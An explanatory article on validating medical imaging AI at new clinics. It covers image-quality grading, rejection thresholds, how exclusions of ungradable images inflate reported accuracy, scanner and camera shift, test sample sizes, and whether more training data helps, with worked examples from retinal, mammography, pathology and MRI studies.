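Any tool that grades image quality needs a human standard, but human graders disagree about which images are gradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, a study in two Kenyan hospitals, compared two graders' verdicts on 105 photographs that another grader had called ungradable. The two agreed that 30 were gradable. One of them accepted 46 in all and saw retinopathy in 11 of those.

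Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between graders. Two graders who each pass most images will often agree by chance, so kappa divides their agreement above the chance level by the maximum possible agreement above that level. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) had two optometrists in Liberia sort 120 retinal photographs into three quality grades, and they agreed on 88.3%. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) had two specialists check photographs from ten Danish general practices, and they agreed on 89.2%. The kappas, which adjust for chance agreement, were 0.81 in Liberia and 0.53 in Denmark. By these figures, chance alone would have produced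 about 38% agreement in Liberia and 77% in Denmark, so the Danish specialists' agreement was much less impressive.

A clinic can run the same test in an afternoon. Two people grade about a hundred images separately, calculate kappa, and discuss the images they disagree on, revising the written definition until it covers them.

### Setting the rejection rule

Quality software usually gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the minimum score for accepting an image. Nderitu and colleagues showed how much this choice matters. Field workers in India had photographed people's eyes in their homes with a handheld camera and no pupil-dilating drops. The researchers trained a small network on 3,261 of the photographs and compared its classifications with an ophthalmologist's at three thresholds.

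| Threshold | Share of photographs rejected | Readable photographs rejected | Unreadable photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40.3% | 554 | 66 |
| 0.23 | 29.2% | 267 | 139 |
| 0.15 | 25.6% | 195 | 185 |

The network separated gradable from ungradable photographs well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its rejection rate could be 26% or 40% depending on the threshold. Some of the errors in the table may be the ophthalmologist's, since a second ophthalmologist agreed with the first at a kappa of only 0.59, while the network reached 0.69 at the two lower thresholds.

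The right threshold depends on the consequences of a rejection. Someone using a portable camera in a patient's home can take another picture in seconds, so a strict threshold does little harm. In the Thai clinics, where patients whose images were rejected had to travel to a specialist, a more lenient threshold would be better, as long as someone reviews the borderline photographs.

The rule also needs to state how many retakes staff should attempt, whether they may use eye drops, and who takes over if the images still fail.

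### Quality and age in the German cohort

*The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) analysed how image quality varied across 203,493 retinal photographs of 48,460 adults in a long-term health study. The photographs were taken at 18 centres without pupil-dilating drops. Conditions were good, with certified staff, darkened rooms and one model of camera.

Four free quality programs graded every photograph. They passed 74.4%, 75.9%, 76.6% and 87.1% of the photographs, and 68.2% passed all four. Five experts also graded 100 randomly chosen photographs. The program that passed the most photographs agreed least with the experts, with a correlation of 0.54, against 0.80 to 0.89 for the other three. The cohort kept every picture, including first attempts that staff then repeated, so the share of people with a usable photograph is higher than 68.2%.

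Between 80% and 90% of photographs were gradable among people under 40, compared with 40.8% in the oldest group. Staff photographed the right eye first, and 81.3% of people had a central photograph of that eye that passed all four programs, compared with 74.9% for the left. Both pupils narrow after a flash, which would explain at least some of that difference.

The same four programs passed only 48.7% of the photographs in UK Biobank, a British cohort of people aged 40 to 69. The German cohort includes people as young as 19, so age probably accounts for part of the gap, though the cameras and procedures may have differed too. *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* argues that a screening programme can learn little from small studies of younger people, since many of the people it serves are over 60.

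Roa and colleagues then trained networks to estimate a person's age, sex and blood pressure from the photographs. They trained and tested the networks only on images that one program had graded as good, which left 45,247 people. The best network's average error in estimating age was 2.96 years, but this does not include the other 3,213 people, who were probably older.

### Does a poor score predict a wrong answer?

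Human grades describe how well people can read an image, and a model may fail on different images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) reports a direct test presented by Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The team simulated five common faults, such as blur and noise, on 80 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They set each fault at two levels, the worst that radiologists would still accept and a realistic one that radiologists would not. Thirteen breast radiologists and two commercial AI systems read all the versions.

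| Image quality | Radiologists' AUC | AI system A | AI system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Just acceptable to radiologists | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Unacceptable to radiologists | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Both systems lost 0.04 on images that radiologists would have accepted, so a quality check modelled on radiologists would not have prevented those losses. It would also have rejected images on which system B scored 0.87, still higher than the radiologists' score on perfect images.

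The radiologists' results did not change, so retraining on degraded mammograms might recover much of the performance the AI systems lost, as it did for soft tissue lesions in Makino and colleagues' experiment. But 80 mammograms is a small set, and decisions about whether to recall the patient showed a statistically clear change only for system A on the worst images.

Routine mammograms also suggest that people and models have different weaknesses. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a study in which William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and colleagues analyzed 28,278 screening mammograms. The AI model's specificity was 4.5% lower for each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure, but exposure made no significant difference to radiologists. Stronger breast compression was associated with slightly lower specificity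 for radiologists but not for the model. Machines use more exposure for denser breasts, so breast density may explain part of the model's lower specificity.

A quality score from the AI's own developer may work better, but the clinic should check it. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* examined the score built into RetCAD, a commercial program that reads retinal photographs. Photographs that an ophthalmologist rated best scored 70 on average, and those rated uninterpretable scored 32. RetCAD's accuracy depended on the score and stayed above 60% for scores over 30. An accuracy of 60% is low for a screening test, and a cut-off of 30 would admit many of the photographs that the ophthalmologist couldn't interpret.

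The worst failure is for a model to report that a patient is healthy when the image is unreadable. In the Danish study, the AI program could return a grey result for insufficient quality, but it never did, although the specialists judged 18.6% of the photographs ungradable. By the study's counts, the program gave an all-clear to 58 of the 62 such photographs in the analysis, and two of those 58 eyes had retinopathy. The program counts red spots on the retina, so it gives a blurred photograph with no visible spots the same result as a healthy eye. Training it on more bad photographs, labelled as bad, might have taught it to reject them, but more examples of disease would not have helped.

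Developers can also skip the quality grade and train a second program to predict the first one's mistakes. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) reviews such methods for models that outline organs or tumours. Some estimate how well the whole outline fits, and others mark the pixels most likely to be wrong. The paper notes that these methods give scores or rankings but don't specify how much of an image a reviewer should check, or what share of the errors the reviewer would then miss. A clinic would still have to set those limits itself.

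### How exclusions flatter the results

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The images of 200 people are ungradable, and 30 of those people have the disease. On the other 800, the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

Of the 800 people with gradable images, 70 are diseased and 730 are healthy. The model flags 63 of the diseased people and 73 of the healthy ones, 136 in total. A study that excluded the ungradable images would report a sensitivity of 90%, but the model found only 63 of the clinic's 100 diseased people.

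If the clinic refers all 200 people with ungradable images to a specialist, it makes 336 referrals in total, including 93 of the 100 diseased people. It doesn't refer 657 of the 900 healthy people, so the specificity of the whole service is 73%.

Repeating the photographs with eye drops is cheaper, if staff can do it. For example, 150 of the 200 people might then have a gradable image, and 20 of those 150 might be diseased. The model flags 18 of the 20, plus 13 of the 130 healthy people. The clinic refers the remaining 50 people, of whom 10 are diseased.

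| What the clinic does about the 200 | Diseased people sent on, out of 100 | All referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Sends them home | 63 | 136 |
| Refers them all | 93 | 336 |
| Repeats the photographs with drops, then refers the remaining 50 | 91 | 217 |

The model's published accuracy would be 90% in every row. Exclusions on this scale are common. *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* excluded 442 of 2,094 retinal images (21.1%) for various reasons before calculating accuracy.

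### The Liberian figures

Sam and colleagues tested an AI system on a phone-based camera in the general outpatient department of a hospital in Monrovia. Staff photographed both eyes without drops and could try twice more when the software reported poor quality. The researchers describe their exclusions clearly enough to show how the ungradable share falls. The middle row of the table is calculated from their counts.

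| Group | People | Ungradable images |
|---|---|---|
| All adults photographed | 1,589 | 26.7% |
| After leaving out 232 people with eye conditions that prevented good images | 1,357 | 16.8% |
| After also leaving out 159 people with no gradable eye | 1,198 | 5.8% |

The paper excluded 232 people, nearly all of whom had dense cataracts, and reports imageability as 88.3% (1,198 of the remaining 1,357). Out of all 1,589 people photographed, it was 75.4%. The excluded people had 62 gradable photographs, so the AI system could have read at least one eye in some of these people.

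The accuracy figures come from the 1,198. The AI system found 10 of 11 people with referable retinopathy, meaning moderate disease or worse, and cleared 99.7% of the others. With only 11 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 100%.

Exclusions were most common among people with known diabetes, the group the test is for. Even after the 232 were excluded, 35% of this group had no gradable eye, compared with about 10% of everyone else. That left 52 people with known diabetes in the accuracy analysis, 8 of whom had referable disease. If the disease was equally common among the 28 who dropped out, about four more people had it, and the system found 10 of roughly 15 cases overall. This is a rough estimate from very small numbers, but a dilated examination did find referable retinopathy in one person whose photograph had been too poor to grade.

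More cases may have gone undetected, because few people attended the follow-up. Of the 739 people referred to the eye clinic in the study, for poor images or other eye problems, 218 (29.5%) went. At that rate, specialists in the invented clinic would see only about 9 of the 30 diseased people with ungradable images. Attendance was lower in the Indian study with the 80% rule, where 9 of 64 referred people saw an ophthalmologist and some of the others were busy with the harvest.

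Sam and colleagues state that their figures apply only to people with a gradable eye, not to the whole screening service. They also note that the AI system and the human graders used the same photographs, so neither could find disease that the photographs did not show.

### Who the ungradable people are

Leaving out people with ungradable images can bias a study as well as make it smaller, because they are not a random sample of patients. In Scotland's national screening data, *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* found that people with ungradable first photographs were about 12 years older than the rest and had higher systolic blood pressure, though their blood sugar was slightly better.

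It is harder to tell whether people whose first photographs were ungradable had more retinopathy. More than a quarter of them still had ungradable photographs at the next screening, so the true share with the disease could be anywhere from 10.0% to 38.4%. Among people whose first photographs were readable, it was 19.3%, which is within that range. The Scottish programme uses a microscope to examine the eyes of people with ungradable photographs, but at the time it did not routinely enter the results in the central database. A clinic that records those results can check whether its own patients with ungradable photographs have more retinopathy.

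In *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*, people with an ungradable image in at least one eye were older, poorer, and more likely to be male and not White. They also had higher rates of every medical condition the researchers considered. A study that excludes these people tests its model on a healthier and wealthier group than the patients at a clinic.

Sometimes the disease itself spoils the image. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* compared eye-hospital patients who had a usable measurement of the optic disc with the 21.4% who did not. Among those without a usable measurement, 10.0% had a retinal detachment and 7.5% had bleeding into the gel of the eye, compared with 1.2% and 1.5% of the others. Patients with either condition need to see a specialist quickly, and repeated attempts at a better photograph would delay that. Such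 patients will be much rarer in a screening programme.

### What an imageability of 99% means

Imageability is the share of people from whom a system obtains images good enough to give a result. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report imageability of about 99% in three trials of AEYE-DS, a system that reads one photograph per eye. The operators had never photographed a retina before. AEYE Health, which makes the system, employs some of the authors.

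The protocol explains much of the difference from Liberia. The operator had three attempts to take a photograph the software would accept. If all three failed, staff gave eye drops and the operator had three more. The trials also excluded people with a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, or with blurred vision, floaters, or vision loss that glasses couldn't correct, which would remove many people with advanced cataract. The participants' average age was 55 to 58. The paper reports over 1,200 patients, but 317 people took part in two of the trials, so there were about 880 different people.

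AEYE-DS needs only one picture of each eye, which also helps to limit ungradable results. The history of the English programme cites a comparison in which 15.3% of seven-photograph sets and 1.5% of two-photograph sets were ungradable.

A system can also achieve high imageability by accepting bad photographs. The Danish program had an imageability of 100% because it never rejected a photograph. The AEYE-DS trials offer better evidence that the accepted images were usable. Every participant then had professional photographs through dilated pupils and a scan of the central retina, which three readers at an independent centre graded. Compared with their grades, the system's sensitivity was 92% to 93% and its specificity 89% to 94%.

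A clinic considering the system should first check whether its staff are allowed to give eye drops, which many primary care clinics avoid. In the largest trial, 88% of participants could be imaged without drops, so a clinic that can't use them should plan for an imageability of 88% at best, and less if its patients are older.

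## Testing the model on images from the new site

A system can get usable photographs from 99% of patients and still misread many of the photographs. To measure the model's accuracy, a clinic has to run it on its own patients' images and compare the results with a trusted diagnosis, such as a biopsy or a specialist's reading. If the model does badly, the clinic also needs to know whether the device or the patients caused the drop in accuracy, because the remedies differ. Of the four usual test designs, only a comparison of two devices on the same patients or slides can separate the two causes.

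| Design | What differs between training and testing | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the same site | Only the individual patients | Whether the model works on new people at its home site |
| External validation | Devices, staff, patients and often the reference diagnosis | Whether the finished model works at that particular site |
| Leaving out one site in turn | The same things, once for each site | How much a training method tends to lose at unfamiliar sites |
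| Same patient or slide on two devices | Only the device | How much of a loss the device causes |

### Held-out patients and external validation

In the simplest design, developers set aside some patients and test the model on them at the end. They have to set aside all of a patient's images, not just some. Pritha and colleagues, who tested liver models on three MRI scanners, also compared splitting by image with splitting by patient, using 25,853 small squares cut from the lymph node slides of only 51 patients. A general-purpose foundation model separated tumour from normal tissue with an AUC of 0.998 when they divided the squares at random between training and testing, but 0.849 when they kept each patient's squares together. The AUC of two models pretrained on pathology slides fell by no more than 0.015. Even with a correct split, the training and test images come from the same devices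 and staff, so the test doesn't measure how the model performs at other sites.

External validation tests a model at another site, but many things change at once. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) presents a model that predicts from a slide how the laboratory preserved the tissue. Its AUC was 0.94 on held-out slides from its original collection and 0.88 on a public collection from another scanner by the same manufacturer, Leica. At two hospitals with Philips and 3DHISTECH scanners, the AUC was 0.72, and accuracy fell from 89% on the original collection to 56% and 50%.

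The paper attributes the fall to the scanners, which is plausible because the model did worst with unfamiliar manufacturers. But those two hospitals also have their own laboratories, which may preserve, cut and stain tissue differently, and preservation is what the model judges. Rescanning some of their slides on a Leica machine would show how much of the loss came from the scanner.

### How often developers test elsewhere

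*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covered 213 studies published between 2018 and March 2026. Only 18.8% of the studies included an external test, and none reported how much performance fell with noisier images, lower resolution or a different source of scans. The average AUC in the studies that classified tumours was 0.960.

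Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for diagnostic models with both an internal and an external test. They screened 318 records and excluded 211 at the first stage for lacking external validation, even though their search terms included validation. After further exclusions, six studies of CT or MRI remained. The median fall in AUC from the internal to the external test was small, about 0.03. But six studies is a very small sample, and developers whose models fail elsewhere may be less likely to publish the result.

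*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) covers a larger collection and reports a worse result, a median fall of about 0.09 across 100 studies of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and CT. It also tests whether a reader could have predicted each model's fall from 13 features that the developers reported, including the size of the training set, the type of network, the number of training centres and the model's AUC at its original sites.

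The predictions were worse than guessing the average fall every time, and using more features made them worse. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that guess, was −0.34 with three features and −0.61 with all 13.

The preprint concludes that developers report the wrong things. Chance may be as much to blame, because the AUC from a small external test is partly luck, which no description of the model can predict. The preprint is also weak evidence. Its search found exactly 100 records and kept all of them, which is very unusual. Brak and colleagues started with 1,535 and kept 213. Still, nothing in these reviews suggests that a clinic can use a model's published description to estimate how much performance the model will lose there, so the clinic has to test the model on its own images.

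### Leaving one scanner out

A developer with images from several sites can simulate a new site by training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each site. In November 2026, Pritha and colleagues compared this design with the more common *pooled cross-validation*, in which developers split all the patients into, say, five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this for each group. The split ignores site, so each scanner appears in both the training and the test images.

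The 460 liver MRI examinations came from a Philips 3 T scanner (157 examinations), a Siemens 3 T scanner (230) and a Siemens 1.5 T scanner (73). One model was a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It used measurements of the liver's shape, brightness and texture. Its AUC for detecting cirrhosis on the Siemens 1.5 T scanner was 0.726 in the pooled test, but only 0.171 when it was trained on images from the other two scanners alone. An AUC of 0.171 means that it usually ranked patients without cirrhosis above those who had it.

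The cause was a programming error. The software was supposed to isolate the liver before measuring it, but for some image orientations it selected a region that missed the liver. In 115 of the 460 examinations, 189 of the 198 measurements defaulted to zero. On the two training scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the forest learned to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the 1.5 T scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had cirrhosis. The pooled test hid the problem because some of those 22 were always in the training set, so the forest could learn the exception.

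With the error fixed, the pooled AUC dropped to 0.568 and the left-out AUC rose to 0.519, so part of the earlier pooled score had come from the error. To see whether this was a fluke, Pritha and colleagues corrupted the measurements from one scanner in 24 different ways. The pooled AUC never changed by more than 0.013, while the AUC with that scanner left out fell by up to 0.090. A clinic that receives only pooled results from a developer should ask for the left-out ones.

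The design also changed which model looked best. Pritha and colleagues paired patients from the same scanner who had different degrees of scarring, and scored each model by how often it ranked the two correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUC.

| Model | Every scanner in training | Test scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |

The difference between the models could have been due to chance when the training set included every scanner, but the forest was clearly worse when the test scanner was left out.

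The network's default threshold of 0.5 also failed, giving the same accuracy for cirrhosis as calling every patient free of the disease. On the Siemens 3 T scanner, where 61% of patients had cirrhosis, that accuracy was 39%. A threshold chosen using the diagnoses of that scanner's patients raised it to 74%, compared with 61% for calling everyone cirrhotic.

The audit covers one dataset, and the scanners had different patients, so it can't show how much of the network's fall from 0.750 to 0.646 came from the scanners themselves. Pritha and colleagues had also used the 1.5 T scanner to check earlier versions of their models, so it wasn't truly new. For cirrhosis, the network did better on that scanner when they left it out (AUC 0.717) than when they included it (0.587). A left-out site fairly represents a new one only if nobody looked at its results while designing the model.

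### One slide on several scanners

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary slide of a lung tumour whether it has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Patients with the mutation can take drugs that target it. The researchers trained EAGLE on 5,174 slides from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, then tested it on slides from other hospitals. They also tested it on images of the same slides from several scanners.

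| Source of slides | Scanner | Scans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | Philips | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Aperio | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, New York | Pramana | 259 | 0.884 |
| Sahlgrenska, Gothenburg | Hamamatsu | 95 | 0.772 |
| Technical University of Munich | Two Aperio models | 76 | 0.808 |

At Mount Sinai, switching scanners changed the AUC by no more than 0.014. The training images all came from Aperio scanners, so the Philips and Pramana machines were new to the model. Some slides failed to scan on the Aperio and Pramana machines, so the three sets of slides aren't identical, but 224 slides were scanned on all three.

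The results from Gothenburg and Munich were lower. The scanner is an unlikely explanation, at least in Munich, where the hospital used the same two types of Aperio scanner as the training hospital. If the fall there is real, the patients or slide preparation are more likely causes.

The difference in AUC between Mount Sinai and the two European hospitals may be due to chance. The 76 Munich scans came from only 41 patients. In Gothenburg, if 20 of the 95 tumours had the mutation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC would run from about 0.64 to 0.90, which includes all three Mount Sinai results. The study gives good evidence that this model ranks slides about equally well on different scanners, but little evidence either way about how well it works at the two European hospitals.

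The model didn't always give a slide the same score on different scanners. Across the 224 slides, the correlation between scores from two scanners was 0.94 for Aperio and Pramana but 0.83 for Philips and either of the others. Campanella and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but a correlation can't detect a constant shift, such as every score being 0.1 higher on one scanner.

EAGLE's thresholds leave little room for such a shift. In the proposed workflow, a patient skips the rapid laboratory test for the mutation if the score is below a low threshold or above a high one. The strictest pair is 0.004 and 0.999. Campanella and colleagues chose the thresholds on earlier patients, then ran a four-month *silent trial*, in which the model scored new cases but doctors didn't act on the results. Among 197 patients, the strictest pair would have saved 18% of rapid tests, against an expected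 25%. A more lenient pair would have saved 43%, as expected. The trial was at the hospital that supplied the training slides, so it shows that the thresholds kept working there over time, but not that they would suit another hospital's scanner.

Other comparisons of identical slides suggest that this needs checking. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines. Two of the machines were the same Hamamatsu model, so differences between them indicate how much variation to expect even without a change of scanner model. The team tested 13 pathology foundation models and one network trained on everyday photographs. As already described for pathology models, AUC stayed stable while the probabilities shifted. *Pathology Foundation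 Models are Scanner Sensitive* studied the same EGFR task as Campanella and colleagues and found that outputs depended on the scanner.

A clinic that rescans slides should calculate the average difference between paired scores as well as their correlation. *UWarp* (2025) uses both measures. Its software lines up five scans of each slide so researchers can compare a breast cancer model's score for the same patch of tissue on every scanner. Comparing patches can reveal errors that cancel out in the whole-slide scores.

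### Two cameras, one eye

Retinal cameras use no harmful radiation, so staff can photograph the same eye with two of them. In *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) photographed 367 patients at an eye hospital in southern India with both a portable Optain camera and a desktop Topcon. A model trained on desktop photographs graded 75.9% of the portable images correctly and 77.8% of the desktop ones. The gap is small, but the model produced more false positives on the portable images, often grading a healthy eye as having moderate disease.

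These results cover only the 555 of 732 pairs in which both photographs were gradable. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the portable camera's maker. Staff took the pictures one after the other without eye drops, so the first camera's flash may have narrowed the pupil for the second. A clinic that runs this test should alternate which camera goes first.

Leaving out eyes with an ungradable image can hide the main difference between two cameras. In *Performance of a New Tabletop Non-mydriatic Fundus Camera*, a pilot study of 485 eyes, the new Oivi camera produced 39 inconclusive images and a Topcon camera produced 23. Among the 435 eyes with readable images from both cameras, the gradings agreed more than 97.5% of the time, which makes the cameras look interchangeable.

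Twelve eyes were inconclusive on both cameras, 27 only on the Oivi and 11 only on the Topcon. If both cameras were equally likely to give an inconclusive result, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in roughly one in 70 studies. The Topcon photographs showed moderate or worse retinopathy in 43 eyes, five of which had no usable Oivi image. One eye had advanced disease on the Oivi image but no usable Topcon image.

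### Two failures that need different repairs

Once a clinic has scores and diagnoses for its own patients, it can work out how the model is failing. Suppose the model gives healthy people scores centred on 0 and diseased people scores centred on 2. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the clinic flags everyone who scores above 1.28.

If a new device adds 0.5 to every score, perhaps because its images are brighter, the ranking stays the same but more healthy people cross the threshold. If the device instead blurs the images, the centres of the two groups might move closer together, from 2 apart to 1.2.

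| Situation | Threshold | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development site | 1.28 | 0.92 | 76% | 90% |
| Device adds 0.5 to every score | 1.28 | 0.92 | 89% | 78% |
| Same device, new threshold | 1.78 | 0.92 | 76% | 90% |
| Groups only 1.2 apart | 1.28 | 0.80 | 47% | 90% |
| Same groups, threshold lowered | 0.48 | 0.80 | 76% | 68% |

If every score at the new site is 0.5 higher, raising the threshold by 0.5 fully corrects the shift. If the scores of patients with and without the disease move closer together, changing the threshold can restore either the old sensitivity or the old specificity, but not both. Whether more training would help depends on whether the new images still contain the evidence of disease.

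Both problems can occur together. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* tests networks that recognise dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The data came from 150 breast cancers, 50 from each of three scanners, and the researchers left out one scanner at a time. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of dividing cells the network finds with the share of cells it flags that are dividing. A perfect score is 1.

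One small network, trained to imitate a large foundation model, had an F1 of 0.725 on scanners left out of training when it used the threshold from the training scanners. Choosing the threshold with labels from the new scanner raised the F1 to 0.762. The large model reached 0.814, so the better threshold closed about two-fifths of the gap. Closing more of it required changes to the network itself.

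Published sensitivity and specificity may help identify which failure occurred. One of the six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed tested a program that finds neck fractures on CT. Its sensitivity was 85% on the internal test and 86% on the external test, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. If the scores follow bell curves like those above, those of people with and without fractures must have moved closer together. A new threshold can't fix that, even though sensitivity held up. If all the scores had only shifted, by enough to cut specificity to 70%, sensitivity would have risen to about 98%.

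The external patients were older, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that poorer scans or age-related changes in anatomy could explain the false alarms. The study included only 50 people with fractures and 50 without, and it can't separate these two causes.

Scores without diagnoses aren't enough to identify a shift. In the invented example, the average score is 0.1 at a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease. If the new device adds 0.5, the average becomes 0.6. But the average would also be 0.6 with the old device if 30% of patients had the disease.

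In the study of dividing cells, the small network flagged 21% of cells on one scanner, when 35% were dividing. Three standard methods for estimating the share of dividing cells from the scores alone put it between 4% and 9%, because they treated the scanner's effect on the scores as a change in the cells. A clinic therefore needs either confirmed diagnoses for some of its patients or a paired comparison with the old device.

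### How many patients a test needs

The number of diseased patients determines how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a proportion *p*, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the clinic needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or 139 diseased people. If 5% of its patients have the disease, it has to test 2,780 people. If a fifth of the images are also ungradable, it has to test 3,475. This assumes that people with ungradable images have the disease as often as everyone else. If they have it more often, the disease will be rarer among the rest, and the clinic will need still more patients.

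*Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that a program called EyeCheckup, used with a hand-held camera, detected 114 of the 126 people with more than mild retinopathy in a group of 875. Its sensitivity was 90.5%, with a confidence interval from 84% to 95%. If there had been only 30 diseased people and the program had detected 27, the interval would have run from about 74% to 97%, which is too wide to distinguish an excellent screening test from a poor one.

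Few clinics can test 3,475 patients before they start using a model. They could instead use old images from 139 patients with a confirmed diagnosis. However, archived cases often have more obvious disease than the people who come for screening, which makes the model look better than it is. Suleman and colleagues rated the neck fracture study as having a high risk of bias because it selected patients by diagnosis. Old images may also come from a machine the clinic has since replaced.

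Measuring specificity requires testing far fewer people, because most people in a screening clinic are healthy. By the same formula, 139 healthy people are enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within 5 points, and the clinic would have them after testing about 150 people with gradable images. The clinic can therefore detect a rise in false alarms, such as the one that lowers specificity from 90% to 78% in the invented example, long before it can estimate precisely how often the model misses disease.

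Comparing devices takes even more patients, and studies often claim that devices are equivalent on weak evidence. *Deep learning–based CT lesion analysis and radiological burden stratification* (Zheng and Zakaria, 2026) reports no significant difference between scanner manufacturers for a model that outlines pneumonia on CT. The external test had 77 scans, 28 from GE, 26 from Siemens and 23 from Philips. Overlap with the radiologists' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.847 at the original hospital and 0.821 at the external one. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.08, a comparison of two groups of 25 would miss a true difference of 0.04 more than half the time. So the study could easily have missed a difference between manufacturers larger than the 0.026 drop between the two hospitals.

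*Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes one program's accuracy as consistent across four retinal cameras, with about 190 people per camera. Sensitivity for more than mild retinopathy was between 93% and 100% on every camera, but the confidence interval for one ran from 86% to 100%, so the study could have missed sizeable differences. Specificity clearly differed, from 100% with the Crystal Vue camera to about 86% with the Topcon, which means about 14 false alarms per 100 healthy people. Differences between the patients could explain some of that gap, because the four groups don't seem to have been the same people. The percentages imply that 47 people in the Canon group had the disease, compared with 34 in the Zeiss group.

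Measuring a shift between two devices takes far fewer people if each person is photographed on both. Suppose a person's scores on the two devices usually differ by about 0.3 at random, on the scale of the invented example. With 20 people photographed on both devices, the clinic can measure a constant shift to within about 0.13, which is easily enough to notice a shift of 0.5. With different people on each device, it would need about 440 per device for the same precision. If both devices are available, a clinic can do the paired test in a day, and it doesn't need to know who has the disease.

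## Deciding whether more training data will help

When a local test shows that a model does worse at a new site, the developer often offers to retrain it on more data. Collecting and labelling a few thousand images can take months, so it is worth finding out first what the model lacks. The table lists four shortages, and a model can have several at once.

| What is lacking | Typical sign | Remedy |
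|---|---|---|
| Images | Many errors even at the home site, where accuracy still rises as the training set grows | More images of the same kind |
| Kinds of device and site | Good results at home and poor ones at the new site, though skilled readers can read the new images | Images from the missing devices and sites |
| Independence of device and disease | Excellent results on pooled data, but no improvement within any one hospital | Healthy and ill people from every device, in similar proportions |
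| Evidence in the image | Retraining on many such images does not restore accuracy | A better image, or other information about the patient |

### Too few images

More images reduce a model's errors, but each further gain takes more images than the last. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, tested a formula in which the error on new images shrinks roughly in proportion to

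*K* / *N*^(1/*m*)

Here *N* is the number of training images, and *m* is roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. *K* measures how alike two images with different labels can be. Halving the error takes 2^*m* times as many images, which is 32 times as many if *m* is 5 and about 1,000 times if *m* is 10.

Konz and Mazurowski trained six types of network on seven radiology collections and four collections of everyday pictures, with 500 to 1,750 training images each. For collections of the same size and similar *m*, the networks made more errors on the medical images, where *K* was typically about two and a half times as high. The higher *K* makes sense because a small tumour changes a scan's label but very little of the image. Other differences between the images could also have contributed to the gap in errors. The formula assumes that labels are correct and that new images come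 from the same source as the training set, so it can't predict the effect of changing scanners.

Much larger studies have since found similarly slow gains. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued training two published foundation models on chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. They used sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million images, with each set including all the smaller ones. One model, MedImageInsight, learns by matching images with radiologists' reports, and the other, RAD-DINO, learns from images alone.

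The researchers then trained a small classifier on top of each model to recognise findings such as rib fractures. They scored it by average precision (0 to 100), which is higher when a model flags true cases with few false alarms. With only 30,000 of the hospital's own images, MedImageInsight beat its published version on rib fractures. With all 3.5 million, its rib fracture score rose from 45.1 to 51.8, and its average over 20 tasks rose from 50.3 to 52.8.

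Other tasks needed more images. Both models needed about 100,000 images to beat their published versions on the average finding, and at least a million to write better reports. Based on the curve that Ilse and colleagues fitted, ten times as many images would raise MedImageInsight's average score by about 3% and RAD-DINO's by about 1%.

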